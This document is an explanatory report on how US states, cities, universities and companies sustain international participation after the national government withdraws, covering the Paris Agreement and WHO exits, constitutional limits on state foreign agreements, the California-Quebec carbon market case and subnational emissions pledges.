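# How states, cities, universities, laboratories and companies keep up international participation after their national government withdraws

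## What a withdrawal ends and what it can leave in place

When a national government leaves an international agreement or project, the country's ties with the other members do not all end at once. Some belong to states, cities, universities, laboratories and companies, which may go on sending people, data or money. Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026) confirmed from the participant lists that the US government sent no delegation to the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Yet Nieuws.nl's *Democratische politici uit VS massaal naar klimaattop* (2026) counted about 120 American lawmakers, governors, mayors and local officials there. How much such people can keep going is unresolved for climate and health bodies. The same question would arise if a country left a joint AI project, a proposed arrangement for several countries to build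 or study the most capable AI systems together.

### Members and everyone else

A member state (in a treaty, a party) is a country that has formally joined and holds the rights and duties of membership. Withdrawal is the formal act by which a national government ends that membership, usually after a notice period. Re-entry is a withdrawn country's return to membership, including the legal and practical steps required. Some organisations also admit observers, bodies that may attend meetings or follow procedures but have no vote.

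Joining, leaving and rejoining are all acts of a national government. Even California, which has good reason to emphasize what a state can do, concedes in a press release that formally joining the Paris Agreement takes federal action (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Weak Trump retreats from Paris Agreement as California leads climate action*, 2026).

Subnational governments are those below the national level, such as a US state, a province or a city. Non-state actors are outside government and include companies, universities, foundations and associations. In the United States, the two groups together are usually called non-federal actors. California co-founded the U.S. Climate Alliance on 1 June 2017, and it now has 24 governors whose states make up 60% of the US economy, according to the California governor's office. America Is All In is a broader climate coalition that includes states,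 cities, tribal nations, businesses and other institutions. A state dealing with a foreign government often signs a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of planned cooperation that is normally not legally binding. California signed several around the 2025 climate summit, including one with Chile on methane and one with Nigeria on transport and ports.

Two groups fit this division badly. Members of Congress are federal officials but do not speak for the executive branch, which conducts treaty business. National laboratories belong to the national government, although in the United States contractors usually run them.

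### The American exits, 2017 to 2026

Much of the recent evidence comes from the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement twice. Under this 2015 climate treaty, each party submits its own emissions target, called a nationally determined contribution.

President Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 1 June 2017. Under Article 28, a party can give notice only after the agreement has been in force for that party for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. *UN officially notified of US intention to withdraw from Paris climate pact* (UN News, 2017) explained these rules when the United States told the UN that it would leave as soon as it could. The agreement had entered into force on 4 November 2016, so the United States gave formal notice on 4 November 2019 and left on 4 November 2020. President Biden accepted the agreement again on 20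 January 2021, and the country rejoined on 19 February, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline.

That first absence lasted 107 days. For almost three and a half years before it, the states and cities that had promised to stand by the Paris Agreement were in a country that still belonged to it. Their actions between 2017 and 2020 are good evidence of how states and cities respond when their government announces it will leave, but weaker evidence of how they respond once it has left.

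The second exit was faster because more than three years had passed since the United States rejoined, so only the one-year notice period applied. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and the UN received the notification a week later. The United Nations notice *United States of America* (2025) gives 27 January 2026 as the date of effect.

Three weeks before that date, on 7 January 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on leaving 66 more bodies. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith points out in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from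 Internationalism* (2026) that the memorandum is an instruction to federal agencies, not itself a withdrawal. The formal step to leave the convention followed on 27 February 2026 and takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a second United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026). The United States was therefore still a party to the convention during the Antalya summit and chose not to take part in the convention's negotiations.

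The date of the US exit from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, is disputed. The US health department (HHS) gives it as 22 January 2026 in its *Fact Sheet* and calls the legal process complete, but the WHO does not accept this. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause. The United States alone reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948, on condition that it gave a year's notice and first met its financial obligations for the current year. It has not met those obligations. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* put the unpaid dues for 2024 and 2025 at $278 million and quoted the State Department's refusal to pay.

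In May 2026 a committee of the World Health Assembly, the meeting of all WHO members, agreed to suspend the US vote from May 2027 if the US debt is still unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026). This decision implies that the United States is still a member, since only members have a vote to suspend. The WHO's former legal counsel, Gian Luca Burci, also concluded that, for the organisation, the United States remains a member until it pays. A diplomat in Geneva described the position to Langrand (2026) as a "grey zone", and another said members widely agreed that drawing attention to it would help nobody. 22 January 2026 is therefore best read as the day the US government stopped behaving as a member.

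### Eight parts of participation

The health department's list of what it did separates the actions that the word "withdrawal" groups together. The government ended its funding, recalled staff and contractors from WHO offices, suspended or dropped hundreds of joint activities, and left the committees, governing structures and technical working groups. It could have done any one of these without the others, and it did not fully carry out all of them. The HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* of the same day allows for contact with the WHO where Americans' health and safety require it.

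Verfassungsblog finds the same unevenness across the bodies listed in the January memorandum. Many are offices inside the United Nations with no separate US membership to end, so "leaving" them means not taking part and making no voluntary contributions, while the US still legally owes its regular UN dues. Others are informal groups not based on a treaty.

It helps, then, to take participation apart into eight components:

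- A vote, meaning a share in the members' formal decisions. It goes with membership, and a member in arrears can lose it sooner.
- Legal duties under the treaty or the organisation's constitution. These stop when the exit takes effect, though old debts can outlast them.
- Money. The United States paid the WHO about $111 million a year in mandatory dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions, on HHS figures, so more than four-fifths of the sum was never a duty of membership.
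- Promises carried out, such as emissions cuts that a country pledged and that somebody in it then makes.
- Presence at meetings, whether as a delegate, an observer or a guest.
- Technical work: the hours that experts put into assessments, standards, outbreak alerts or experiments.
- Equipment and data. A project may count these, along with staff or services, as an in-kind contribution, one that a participant gives in place of money.
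- Personal trust between people who have worked together. No government can hand it over by decree, and none can cancel it that way either.

Only a nation state can hold the vote and the treaty duties. The other six are more open, but they differ greatly in importance, and many ties can survive even when the loss is very large. Health Policy Watch reports that the US departure forced the WHO to cut its coming base budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and to lay off nearly a quarter of its staff. Forty governors attending a health summit would not make up for those cuts.

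### Sustained participation and its neighbours

To sustain participation after the national government has left, a body outside that government must keep supplying at least one of the components while in continuing contact with the organisation or its other members. A rough test is whether those members would lose something if the body stopped. Three other activities are easy to confuse with sustained participation.

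A state can comply with an agreement without participating in it, because compliance alone requires no contact with the other parties. California's greenhouse gas emissions have fallen 21% since 2000 while its economy grew 81%, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom. That period begins fifteen years before the Paris Agreement, and a state can cut emissions under its own laws without working with anyone abroad. The cuts still benefit the atmosphere, but they become participation only when the state reports them to the other parties, answers to them for the result, or works with them on the next round.

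Lobbying to reverse the exit targets the home government. At a press conference in Antalya, Representative Yassamin Ansari said the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections was a chance to start returning to the Paris Agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) notes that the visit did not change the country's treaty status. Such lobbying may eventually bring the government back, but it contributes nothing to the agreement in the meantime.

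Private diplomacy, which means talking to foreign governments about what one's country will do without authority to bind it, is harder to separate out. Before the summit, Representative Sean Casten said the congressional delegation would serve an "important diplomatic function" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US lawmakers to attend climate summit in southern Türkiye*). American politicians in Antalya promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Nobody there could commit the country to that, and Ansari herself expected that a wider return to climate leadership would need a Democratic administration in 2029.

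On a single trip, a governor can agree to share methane data with Chile, call on Washington to rejoin, and tell a minister what the next president will do. Only the data-sharing could count as sustained participation. Not every foreign tie of a US state qualifies, either. California and British Columbia sent wildfire staff to each other in 2025 under an MOU, which is useful cooperation but does not replace anything Washington gave up.

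### The argument for relying on these ties

Those who put their hopes in non-federal actors seldom spell out the reasoning. Newsom's office, for one, simply asserts that states and regions step up when national governments fail to lead. A reconstruction of the argument needs five premises:

1. Others in the country hold something the project needs.
2. They may lawfully go on supplying it.
3. Their government will not stop them.
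4. The project will accept it.
5. What they keep up makes the country's return quicker or cheaper.

The first four premises, if true, support the modest conclusion that the project keeps getting something from the withdrawn country. The fifth is needed only for the more ambitious claim that current ties prepare for the country's later re-entry. The argument has to hold separately for each component. It fails at the first premise for the vote, since no city or company has a vote to offer, but it looks much better for technical work.

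People can disagree about what a project needs. The Marshall Islands' environment minister, Jess Gasper Jr., told reporters in Antalya that his country looks to the United States for leadership and that state and local decisions can make a major difference, Volcovici reported. These are different needs. California can help with local decisions on emissions, but it cannot bring the influence of the world's second-largest emitter to a negotiation.

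The second premise depends on constitutional and treaty law, and it may hold for some forms of tie but not others. A memorandum about exchanging information raises fewer legal problems than a binding agreement.

On the third, the wording of the January 2026 memorandum is somewhat encouraging. It directs only "all executive departments and agencies", and nothing in the Federal Register text forbids a state, a university or a company to deal with the 66 bodies. But the text doesn't guarantee that they can continue to do so, and a government can stop them by other means, such as funding conditions or export rules. In the WHO exit, the recall from WHO offices covered contractors as well as federal employees, which is a bad sign for national laboratories because contractors run most of them.

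The first premise is also in tension with the third. The more a project depends on what a laboratory or company supplies, the more leverage the withdrawing government gains by cutting off that supply. A government that doesn't mind a mayor attending a conference may object to a company providing advanced equipment.

Evidence for the fourth premise so far consists mostly of expressions of goodwill. When the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect, the UN climate secretariat said it "remains committed to working with all US stakeholders", according to World Nuclear News' *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement*. Such a statement shows willingness to cooperate, but a project's own rules determine who may sit in a working group, see data or handle equipment. A project that guards its results closely has more reason than a climate conference to refuse access.

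The fifth premise is the hardest to test. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement thirty days after Biden accepted it, because the treaty required little more than a signature and a short wait. Ties that survived the absence could hardly have shortened that delay, so if they helped, they must have done so in other ways, such as by letting the country make a credible new pledge sooner or by making its partners more likely to believe it.

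## What US states may lawfully agree with foreign governments

A state that wants to keep up foreign ties after Washington leaves an agreement is limited by the text of the US Constitution, which forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for lesser agreements with foreign governments. In practice, states have signed hundreds of these lesser agreements without asking Congress. In 2020 a federal judge upheld one of the most ambitious, which links California's carbon market with Quebec's.

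### The text and the practice

The Treaty Clause in Article I, Section 10 of the US Constitution absolutely bars states from entering into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation". The Compact Clause, in the same section, lets a state make an "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power if Congress consents. Neither clause restricts private companies or private universities, though other laws may.

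The founders did not explain how a treaty differs from a compact. The Supreme Court came close to a strict reading of the consent requirement in *Holmes v. Jennison* (1840), after Vermont's governor ordered a sheriff to hand a murder suspect over to Canada. Four justices thought that even this informal arrangement needed Congress's consent, as Bradley (2023) recounts in *State International Agreements*. On that view, a state would need consent for almost any agreement with a foreign government. According to Murthy in *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec*, the Court has not ruled on an agreement between a state and a foreign country since *Holmes*.

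The Supreme Court took a looser view of agreements between states. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893) it held that a compact needs Congress's consent only if it tends to increase the states' political power in a way that may encroach on federal supremacy. This functional test depends on how an agreement affects the balance of power, whatever its title. The Court has never explicitly applied it to an agreement with a foreign government, but the State Department and several state attorneys general have. Maryland's attorney general used it in 1995 to approve an agreement to provide advisory services to the WHO. That opinion is a useful precedent for the state health departments that have joined the WHO's outbreak network.

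Congress has rarely used its power of consent. It approved a bridge over the Niagara River in 1870 and has acted on only about a dozen foreign agreements since, on bridges, highways, firefighting and emergency management. For a time the federal executive tried to restrict states' agreements instead. In 1909 the US attorney general advised that Minnesota could not make an agreement about a dam on the Canadian border without Congress's consent, and in 1937 the State Department doubted that Florida could agree with Cuba to promote trade even if Congress approved.

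That resistance faded after the Second World War. When a North Dakota senator complained in 2001 about a memorandum between Missouri and Manitoba on water transfers, the State Department's legal adviser replied that the Constitution does not specifically make the executive branch responsible for enforcing the Compact Clause. Bradley finds it telling that the senator wrote to the State Department even though he was a member of Congress, whose consent the clause requires.

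States also avoid the clause by signing MOUs, which they say need no consent because they are not binding. The State Department was more cautious in 2001, treating binding force as an important factor in whether the clause applies but not a requirement. However, it has also helped states word their texts to be nonbinding. Bradley doubts that the distinction deserves so much weight, because governments tend to keep binding and nonbinding promises for the same reasons, such as reputation and the hope of reciprocity, and could rarely sue over either. If that is right, a state loses less than one might expect by signing only an MOU.

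### What the states have signed

For a long time nobody knew how many of these agreements existed, because states generally have no duty to publish them or report them to the federal government. *The International Commitments of the Fifty States* (Scoville 2023) describes hundreds of previously unpublished commitments, which the legal scholar Ryan Scoville obtained through freedom-of-information requests to every major executive department and agency in all fifty states. According to Bradley, more than 600 were in force, and the true number is almost certainly higher. China, including its provinces and cities, was the most frequent partner, followed by Canada and its provinces. About a quarter of the texts used binding language such as "shall".

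The collection has since grown to more than 1,200 commitments, drawn from over 1,400 requests, according to HeinOnline's *500 New Agreements Added to Award-Winning U.S. State Commitments with Foreign Governments*. Many of the added documents date from before 2000, so the larger figure does not mean that the number in force has doubled.

Many of the commitments appear to serve both the state and the country, but Scoville found some in significant tension or outright conflict with federal law or foreign policy. One group of agreements with Chinese authorities expressly promotes technology transfer in fields such as semiconductors, aerospace and biotechnology. Most of these seem to have been made at China's initiative, without federal approval or public disclosure. In 2022 the federal counterintelligence centre warned state and local leaders that Beijing was exploiting such relationships.

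These findings weaken the argument from long practice. The federal government cannot have approved agreements it did not know about, and Bradley suggests that it may have stayed passive only because the agreements have not yet caused serious trouble. Its tolerance of sister-state pacts and tourism deals is poor evidence that it would let a state share strategic technology.

### When foreign policy overrides state law

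An agreement that neither clause prohibits can still be invalid under preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. Three Supreme Court cases extend the rule to foreign affairs.

- *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), which concerned an Oregon inheritance law, established that a state law can fall even without a conflicting statute or treaty if it has more than an incidental effect on foreign relations. The Court has not struck down a state law on this ground since, and Bradley calls the doctrine's present scope uncertain.
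- In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped state bodies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Congress had given the President flexible power over sanctions on Burma, and the state law reduced the economic leverage at his disposal.
- *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law meant to help Holocaust victims recover from insurers. The Court held that it conflicted with the President's policy of resolving such claims through agreements with other governments.

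Lower courts recognize two kinds of foreign affairs preemption. Under conflict preemption, a state law is invalid if it conflicts with an express federal foreign policy. Field preemption can apply without such a policy, but the challenger must prove both that the state acted outside its traditional responsibilities and that it intruded on the federal power over foreign affairs.

### The carbon market on trial

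California and Quebec each run a cap-and-trade system. Each government sets a falling limit on total emissions and issues allowances, each covering one metric ton of greenhouse gas. Companies must hand in enough allowances to cover what they emit, and those that run short can buy from others. Since 1 January 2014, companies in either place have been able to use allowances from the other, and the two governments have auctioned them together. The first 21 joint auctions brought California about $12 billion. A non-profit company, Western Climate Initiative, Inc., runs the auctions and tracks who owns the allowances, but it makes no policy.

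California and Quebec signed a new agreement with Ontario in September 2017, less than four months after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The federal government sued California on 23 October 2019, twelve days before it gave formal notice of withdrawal. California had "veered outside of its proper constitutional lane", according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Lawsuit Against State of California*. The complaint relied on the Treaty Clause, the Compact Clause, the foreign affairs doctrine and the Foreign Commerce Clause, but the government later dropped the Foreign Commerce Clause claim.

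The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the first two claims in March 2020. Its *Memorandum and Order Re: Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2020) treats "treaty" as a term of art for agreements of great political weight, such as military alliances, transfers of sovereignty or general trade privileges. The judge found that a link between two markets, each under its own laws, fell well short of that standard. The federal lawyers had cited a 2007 Supreme Court remark that a state "cannot negotiate an emissions treaty with China or India", but the judge dismissed it as a passing comment in a case about a different issue.

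On the Compact Clause, the judge looked for four marks of a compact that the Supreme Court had listed in a 1985 banking case:

- one side's action takes effect only if the other side acts too;
- the arrangement is limited to a region;
- a joint body regulates;
- neither side can change or end the arrangement alone.

The judge found none of them. The last was the hardest to dismiss, because the agreement allows termination only with the written consent of all parties and asks a departing party to try to give twelve months' notice. But California could still repeal its own regulations at any time, which would end its participation regardless of the agreement's terms. The federal government replied that too much money was at stake for California to walk away. The judge thought this irrelevant because only the legal freedom to leave counted. The agreement also gave California no new power, since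 states could already regulate air pollution.

The same court did not rule on the foreign affairs claim until July, in a second *Memorandum and Order*, Re: Second Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment (2020). It first considered conflict preemption, asking which federal policy the market contradicted. It found that a 1987 climate statute contained little beyond general aims and that the market was consistent with the 1992 UN climate convention. The only remaining candidate was the withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The government argued that Trump had withdrawn to negotiate a better deal, but the judge held that an intention to negotiate is not yet a policy.

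The government also argued that the market would help Canada meet its Paris target. Under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, a party can count emissions cuts made elsewhere towards its own target only if the parties involved authorise it. California and Quebec are not parties, and the United States would soon cease to be one, so nobody could authorise such a transfer from California. This answer helped California win, but it also means that a state can cut emissions and trade allowances without being able, on its own, to have those cuts counted towards another country's target.

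Field preemption was a closer question, and California lost on the first element. The state's climate law expressly aims to encourage other countries to act, and the judge concluded that an international carbon market goes beyond a state's traditional responsibilities. California won because the government could not prove the second element, an intrusion on the federal foreign affairs power. In *Crosby*, allies had protested the Massachusetts law, Japan and the European Union had filed complaints at the World Trade Organization, and the executive had consistently reported that the law hampered its diplomacy. The government offered no comparable evidence against California. The judge accepted as "a distinct possibility" that other countries might prefer to negotiate with California, but did not consider that enough to strike down the market.

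### How far the ruling reaches

The decision comes from a single district court, so it does not bind other judges. The federal government appealed, but the parties agreed to end the case after President Biden took office, so no appeals court has ruled on the reasoning. The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. California* records the dismissal on 22 April 2021.

Bradley considers that reasoning debatable, especially on the Compact Clause. The agreement has articles like a treaty, runs indefinitely, uses "shall" throughout and concerns a subject of national policy. If it needs no consent, the requirement that Congress approve such agreements has largely become a power to object to them. Murthy, who wrote before the rulings, argued that requiring consent would cast doubt on hundreds of other agreements. One is a 2005 agreement on Great Lakes water between eight states and two Canadian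 provinces, which also harmonises rules across the border and never received the consent of Congress. This gives courts a strong practical reason to leave such agreements alone, but it does not show that Bradley's reading of the text is wrong.

The states have treated the ruling as secure enough to rely on. California, Washington State and Quebec signed a linkage agreement in 2026 and expect to operate a joint market in 2027, according to *Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps* (Washington Governor's Office, 2026).

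In April 2026, a new federal suit against California's carbon market was only a possibility, and most of the experts in Carbon Pulse's *Climate superfund suits potential "roadmap" for DOJ challenge to California ETS* (2026) thought it unlikely to succeed. But the Justice Department continues to use the legal theory behind such a challenge. On 4 May 2026, it sued to stop Minnesota from pursuing energy companies over climate change in state court. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Continues Attempt to Block State-Court Climate Suits with Minnesota Complaint* (2026) lists the foreign affairs doctrine among the suit's grounds. The case involves no foreign agreement, but a broad federal victory could make agreements like California's easier to attack.

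The facts would also be different in a new case against California. Murthy cited the Senate's consent to the UN climate convention as one reason Trump could not claim the backing of Congress, and the United States is now leaving that convention. Federal lawyers could argue that leaving both the convention and the Paris Agreement amounts to a policy against international climate cooperation. Under the 2020 reasoning, this argument would probably fail too, because the judge required a definite policy that California's carbon market contradicts. Evidence of diplomatic harm would be a greater threat to California, because the field preemption claim failed for lack of it. Congress could settle the question by passing a statute, as it could with state laws on AI.

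### A lawful memorandum with a political price

On 16 February 2026 Governor Newsom and the British energy secretary, Ed Miliband, signed a memorandum in London on clean energy, carbon markets, methane and nature conservation. It also covers research cooperation on artificial intelligence, quantum technology and fusion.

The UK Government's *UK–California memorandum of understanding* (2026) appears to have been drafted to meet the Compact Clause tests. It creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Neither side's commitments depend on the other's actions, and either side can leave by written notice, which it will try to give 30 days ahead. The memorandum sets up no joint regulator, only an action plan that the British energy department and California's environmental agency will draw up. No money changes hands, and each side pays its own costs. It is hard to see what a court could object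 to, but such cautious terms also guarantee very little. Over its five years, the memorandum may bring experts together and start joint projects, or it may produce only a few seminars.

Trump objected the same day, telling Politico that it was "inappropriate" for Newsom to make such agreements and "inappropriate for them to be dealing with him" (Cai 2026, *Trump derides Newsom and calls his UK deal 'inappropriate'*). The second remark was aimed at the British government, which has much other business with the US federal government. The Independent's *Britain strengthens ties with California* counted the memorandum as Britain's twelfth with a US state, after others with Washington state and Florida. Trump's objection therefore seems to have had more to do with Newsom and climate policy than with states signing memoranda.

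Miliband stood by the agreement, according to *Miliband Stands by Newsom Climate Deal After Trump Backlash* (Shankleman, 2026). So the consequences in this case were a public rebuke and some awkwardness for an ally. A government more dependent on American goodwill might decide that a non-binding memorandum with one state is not worth even those consequences.

### The Canadian provinces

Other federations set different limits. Since 2020, Australian states have needed the national government's approval for any international agreement, binding or not, a rule that Bradley links to Victoria's agreements with China. Canada broadly allows its provinces to make non-binding agreements abroad. It is also an earlier example of a national government leaving a climate treaty while a province continued its climate efforts.

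In December 2011 Canada gave notice that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for industrialised countries, and it left a year later. Quebec established its cap-and-trade system in the same month that Canada gave notice, and linked it with California's in 2014. The link has now lasted almost thirteen years. Canada's exit removed nothing that Quebec's market needed, because the market was based on provincial law and on plans that several provinces and US states had been drawing up since 2007, rather than on the protocol.

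Ontario's carbon market joined those of California and Quebec on 1 January 2018. On 15 June the incoming premier, Doug Ford, announced that the province would leave, and on 29 June the cabinet revoked the regulations. Ontario had agreed to try to give its partners twelve months' notice but gave them none. California continued to accept allowances that Ontario had already issued.

Ontario dismantled its side of the carbon market it shared with California two weeks after announcing that it would leave. Two years later, California's lawyers cited this unhindered departure as evidence that their own state was free to leave, and the judge agreed. A state's foreign agreement is thus legally safest when the state can drop it at will, which is a drawback for a partner looking for something steadier than national policy. The United States, by comparison, had to give a year's notice to leave the Paris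 Agreement.

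## Working towards the Paris targets without the federal government

The US government has abandoned the emissions targets it set under the Paris Agreement, but 24 governors still promise to meet them. Thousands of cities, companies and universities have made similar promises since President Trump first announced a withdrawal in June 2017. Even studies that favour this approach estimate that the most willing states could close only about a third of the gap to the former US target for 2035. Closing most of the remaining gap depends on reluctant states and a future federal government.

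### The coalitions

The governors of Washington State, New York and California founded the U.S. Climate Alliance on the day of Trump's announcement, and nine more states and Puerto Rico soon joined. According to the Washington Governor's Office's *United States Climate Alliance adds 10 new members to coalition*, members originally promised to meet the national goal of cutting emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels, and to meet or exceed the targets of a federal plan for power stations.

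The U.S. Climate Alliance's collective targets have since grown to emissions cuts of 50–52% by 2030 and 61–66% by 2035, then net-zero emissions by 2050 at the latest (U.S. Climate Alliance, 2026). The 2030 and 2035 targets match the former national ones, which appear in *Taking Stock 2025*, a research firm's yearly emissions outlook (Rhodium Group, 2025).

We Are Still In was much broader: nearly 4,000 states, cities, businesses, universities, faith communities and tribal groups joined it to declare their support for the Paris Agreement. For a third initiative, America's Pledge, researchers from the University of Maryland, the Rocky Mountain Institute, the World Resources Institute and other organisations estimated what all these commitments would add up to.

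America Is All In succeeded both. Its co-chairs are the governors of California and Illinois, the mayor of Cleveland and Gina McCarthy, a former head of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They recommitted the coalition to the Paris goals in December 2025, on the agreement's tenth anniversary. According to America Is All In (2025), its members represent two-thirds of the US population and three-quarters of the economy.

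The coalitions account for a smaller share of US emissions than of the US economy. According to the World Resources Institute, the states and cities committed to the Paris Agreement accounted for 68% of the economy in 2019 but only 51% of emissions. Climate Alliance members make up 60% of the economy and only about 40% of emissions. Many of the states with the largest coal, oil and gas industries have not joined.

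The Alliance can work with mayors in some of those states. In September 2026 it formed a partnership with Climate Mayors, a group of more than 350 mayors in 47 states (Washington Governor's Office, *U.S. Governors and Mayors Supercharge State-City Climate Collaboration at Climate Week NYC*, 2026). A mayor can change zoning, waste collection and public transport, but has little say over which power stations a state's utilities build.

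### What binds a member

A state's membership of the Climate Alliance depends on its governor. New Jersey had belonged since 2018, but Governor Mikie Sherrill had to join in March 2026 to continue its membership, and new governors in Delaware, North Carolina and Washington State did the same in 2025. Virginia joined in 2017, later dropped out, and returned in April 2026 when its new governor issued an executive directive, according to the Virginia Governor's Office's *Governor Spanberger Joins Bipartisan Climate Alliance on Earth Day* (2026).

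Leaving the U.S. Climate Alliance is as simple as joining it. Governor Greg Gianforte withdrew Montana in 2021, his first year in office, according to Montana Public Radio's *Gianforte Withdraws Montana From Multi-State Climate Coalition* (2021). Governor Joe Lombardo withdrew Nevada by letter in July 2023. He called the Alliance's goals "ambitious and well-intentioned" but said they conflicted with the state's energy policy, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lombardo withdraws state from US Climate Alliance*.

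Because the U.S. Climate Alliance's targets are collective, a member whose emissions fall slowly doesn't clearly break a promise. Colorado is a member, yet by 2023 it had cut its emissions by only about 16% from 2005 levels, according to an inventory reported by Westword. States outside the Alliance had cut theirs by the same percentage on average.

State law binds a government more firmly than Alliance membership does, but a new administration can sometimes undo a law too. Virginia's previous governor, Glenn Youngkin, pulled the state out of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power stations in the north-east. His successor has signed legislation to rejoin it. Bloomberg Government's *Northeastern Climate Pact's Growth Stalls as Pennsylvania Exits* reports that Pennsylvania has also left the market.

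A governor's climate orders can go unfinished even when the governor stays in office. In December 2021, Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut, one of the first states to join the Alliance, told state agencies to complete 23 climate actions. Pennello (2026) found in *CT has completed just over half of governor's 2021 climate order* that the agencies had completed just over half after four and a half years.

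The Alliance also promises to send the UN climate convention an annual report on what its members have done, according to HPAC Engineering's *States Again Take Lead on Climate Action*. Such reports make the members' cuts a form of participation because they give the other parties information to question and use. Coalition delegations at the climate summits serve a similar purpose. But the governors' report does not have the status of the national reports that the Paris Agreement requires each party to submit for expert review.

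### Counting each cut once

Adding up thousands of pledges is difficult because many cover the same emissions. Suppose a state requires its utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources, a city in that state promises to reach 80%, and a company in the city promises 100%. A simple sum would count some of the same solar farms three times.

The America's Pledge analysis surveyed all 50 states, 285 large cities and a set of companies, and estimated what would have happened in each sector without their policies. It calculated the effect of the policies in physical units, such as terawatt-hours of renewable electricity or numbers of electric vehicles. It also removed overlaps within each state, so that a city or company received credit only for what it added. In the example, the city would add 30 percentage points on its own electricity use, and the company another 20 on its share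 of that use.

The researchers then entered the state totals into a model of the US energy system and economy, which captured knock-on effects between sectors. They left out emissions targets that had no binding mechanism, so they would have counted a state law requiring clean electricity in full, but not a governor's signature on the Alliance's 2035 goal.

*Beyond national climate action* (Kuramochi, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) examined pledges by 79 regions, about 6,000 cities and nearly 1,600 companies in ten large economies. These participants covered a quarter of all emissions in those economies. After removing overlaps, the study found that full implementation of the pledges would leave emissions in 2030 only 3.8–5.5% below the level expected from national policies. Much of the promised reduction would probably have happened under national policies anyway.

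That estimate also assumes that the pledges do not slow action elsewhere. This assumption is a weakness in any such estimate, because a utility that cleans up its supply in one state may run its coal plants harder for customers in another.

### The forecast for 2025 and the outcome

*Accelerating America's Pledge*, the initiative's 2019 report, compared three scenarios for 2030. Under the policies then in force, US emissions would fall to 25% below 2005 levels. If willing states, cities and companies greatly expanded their best policies, the reduction would reach 37%. In that scenario, the leading states would roughly match the policies of California and New York, a middle group would follow more slowly, and the least interested states would make no major changes. Adding strong new federal policy would bring the reduction to 49%.

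The 25% scenario also included existing federal policies, so the World Resources Institute's summary of the report is too generous in crediting "subnational actors" with being on pace for it. Emissions were already about 12% below 2005 levels when the forecast began, which accounts for nearly half of the 25 points, and cheaper technology would have delivered some of the rest. The 12-point difference between the first and second scenarios is a better measure of what non-federal actors might add.

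The report also forecast that existing policies would bring emissions to 19% below 2005 levels in 2025, within a range of 17–21%. *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026) gives the best available estimate for that year, 18%. The forecast was impressively close, given that it was made before the pandemic and before Congress passed large clean-energy tax credits in 2022. It also implied that the US would miss its original 2025 target of 26–28%, which it did by at least eight points.

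Even so, the result is weak evidence of how well states cope without the federal government. Gaffney and King found that the second Trump administration's policies had barely affected emissions by 2025. Emissions rose 2.4% that year mainly because of a cold winter, growing demand for electricity and expensive natural gas, which led utilities to burn more coal.

The more ambitious scenarios now look out of reach. Cutting US emissions 37% by 2030 would require a drop of 19 percentage points in five years, after a drop of only about five in the previous six. *Taking Stock 2026* (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026) projects a reduction of 26–29% by 2030 under current federal and state policy, close to the 25% that America's Pledge had expected without any new effort. For most of the years between the two projections, states that wanted to do more had a sympathetic federal government and generous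 tax credits.

### Three paths to 2035

In October 2025, the University of Maryland group published *Pathways to 2035* (Zhao, Ordonez Olazabal and colleagues, 2025), in which they again modelled three scenarios, this time taking account of the federal rollbacks. They sorted the states into three tiers separately for each sector, based mainly on existing policies, because a state may lead on electricity but lag on transport.

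In the first scenario, nobody adopts new policies. In the second, leading states adopt ambitious policies while the other states do less and move more slowly. In the third, the other states also adopt ambitious policies, and after 2028 the federal government brings back tax credits, power-station rules and vehicle standards.

The table compares the results with the former US target of cutting emissions to 61–66% below 2005 levels by 2035. The study's figures imply that emissions in 2005 were about 6,500 megatonnes (million metric tons of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases), so the target would have allowed about 2,210 to 2,535 megatonnes in 2035.

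| Scenario | Cut from 2005 | Emissions in 2035 | Remaining gap to the former target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 35% | 4,231 Mt | 26–31 points, about 1,700–2,000 Mt |
| Leading states do more | 44% | 3,610 Mt | 17–22 points, about 1,100–1,400 Mt |
| Lagging states and the federal government join in | 56% | 2,869 Mt | 5–10 points, about 330–660 Mt |

Stronger action led by the willing states adds nine points, or 621 megatonnes a year, which is about a third of the original gap. The last step combines new policies in lagging states with the return of the federal government, and adds 12 points, or 741 megatonnes. The study does not separate the two, so its results cannot show how far all fifty states could get without the federal government. Even with action by all the states and the federal government, the country would miss the former target.

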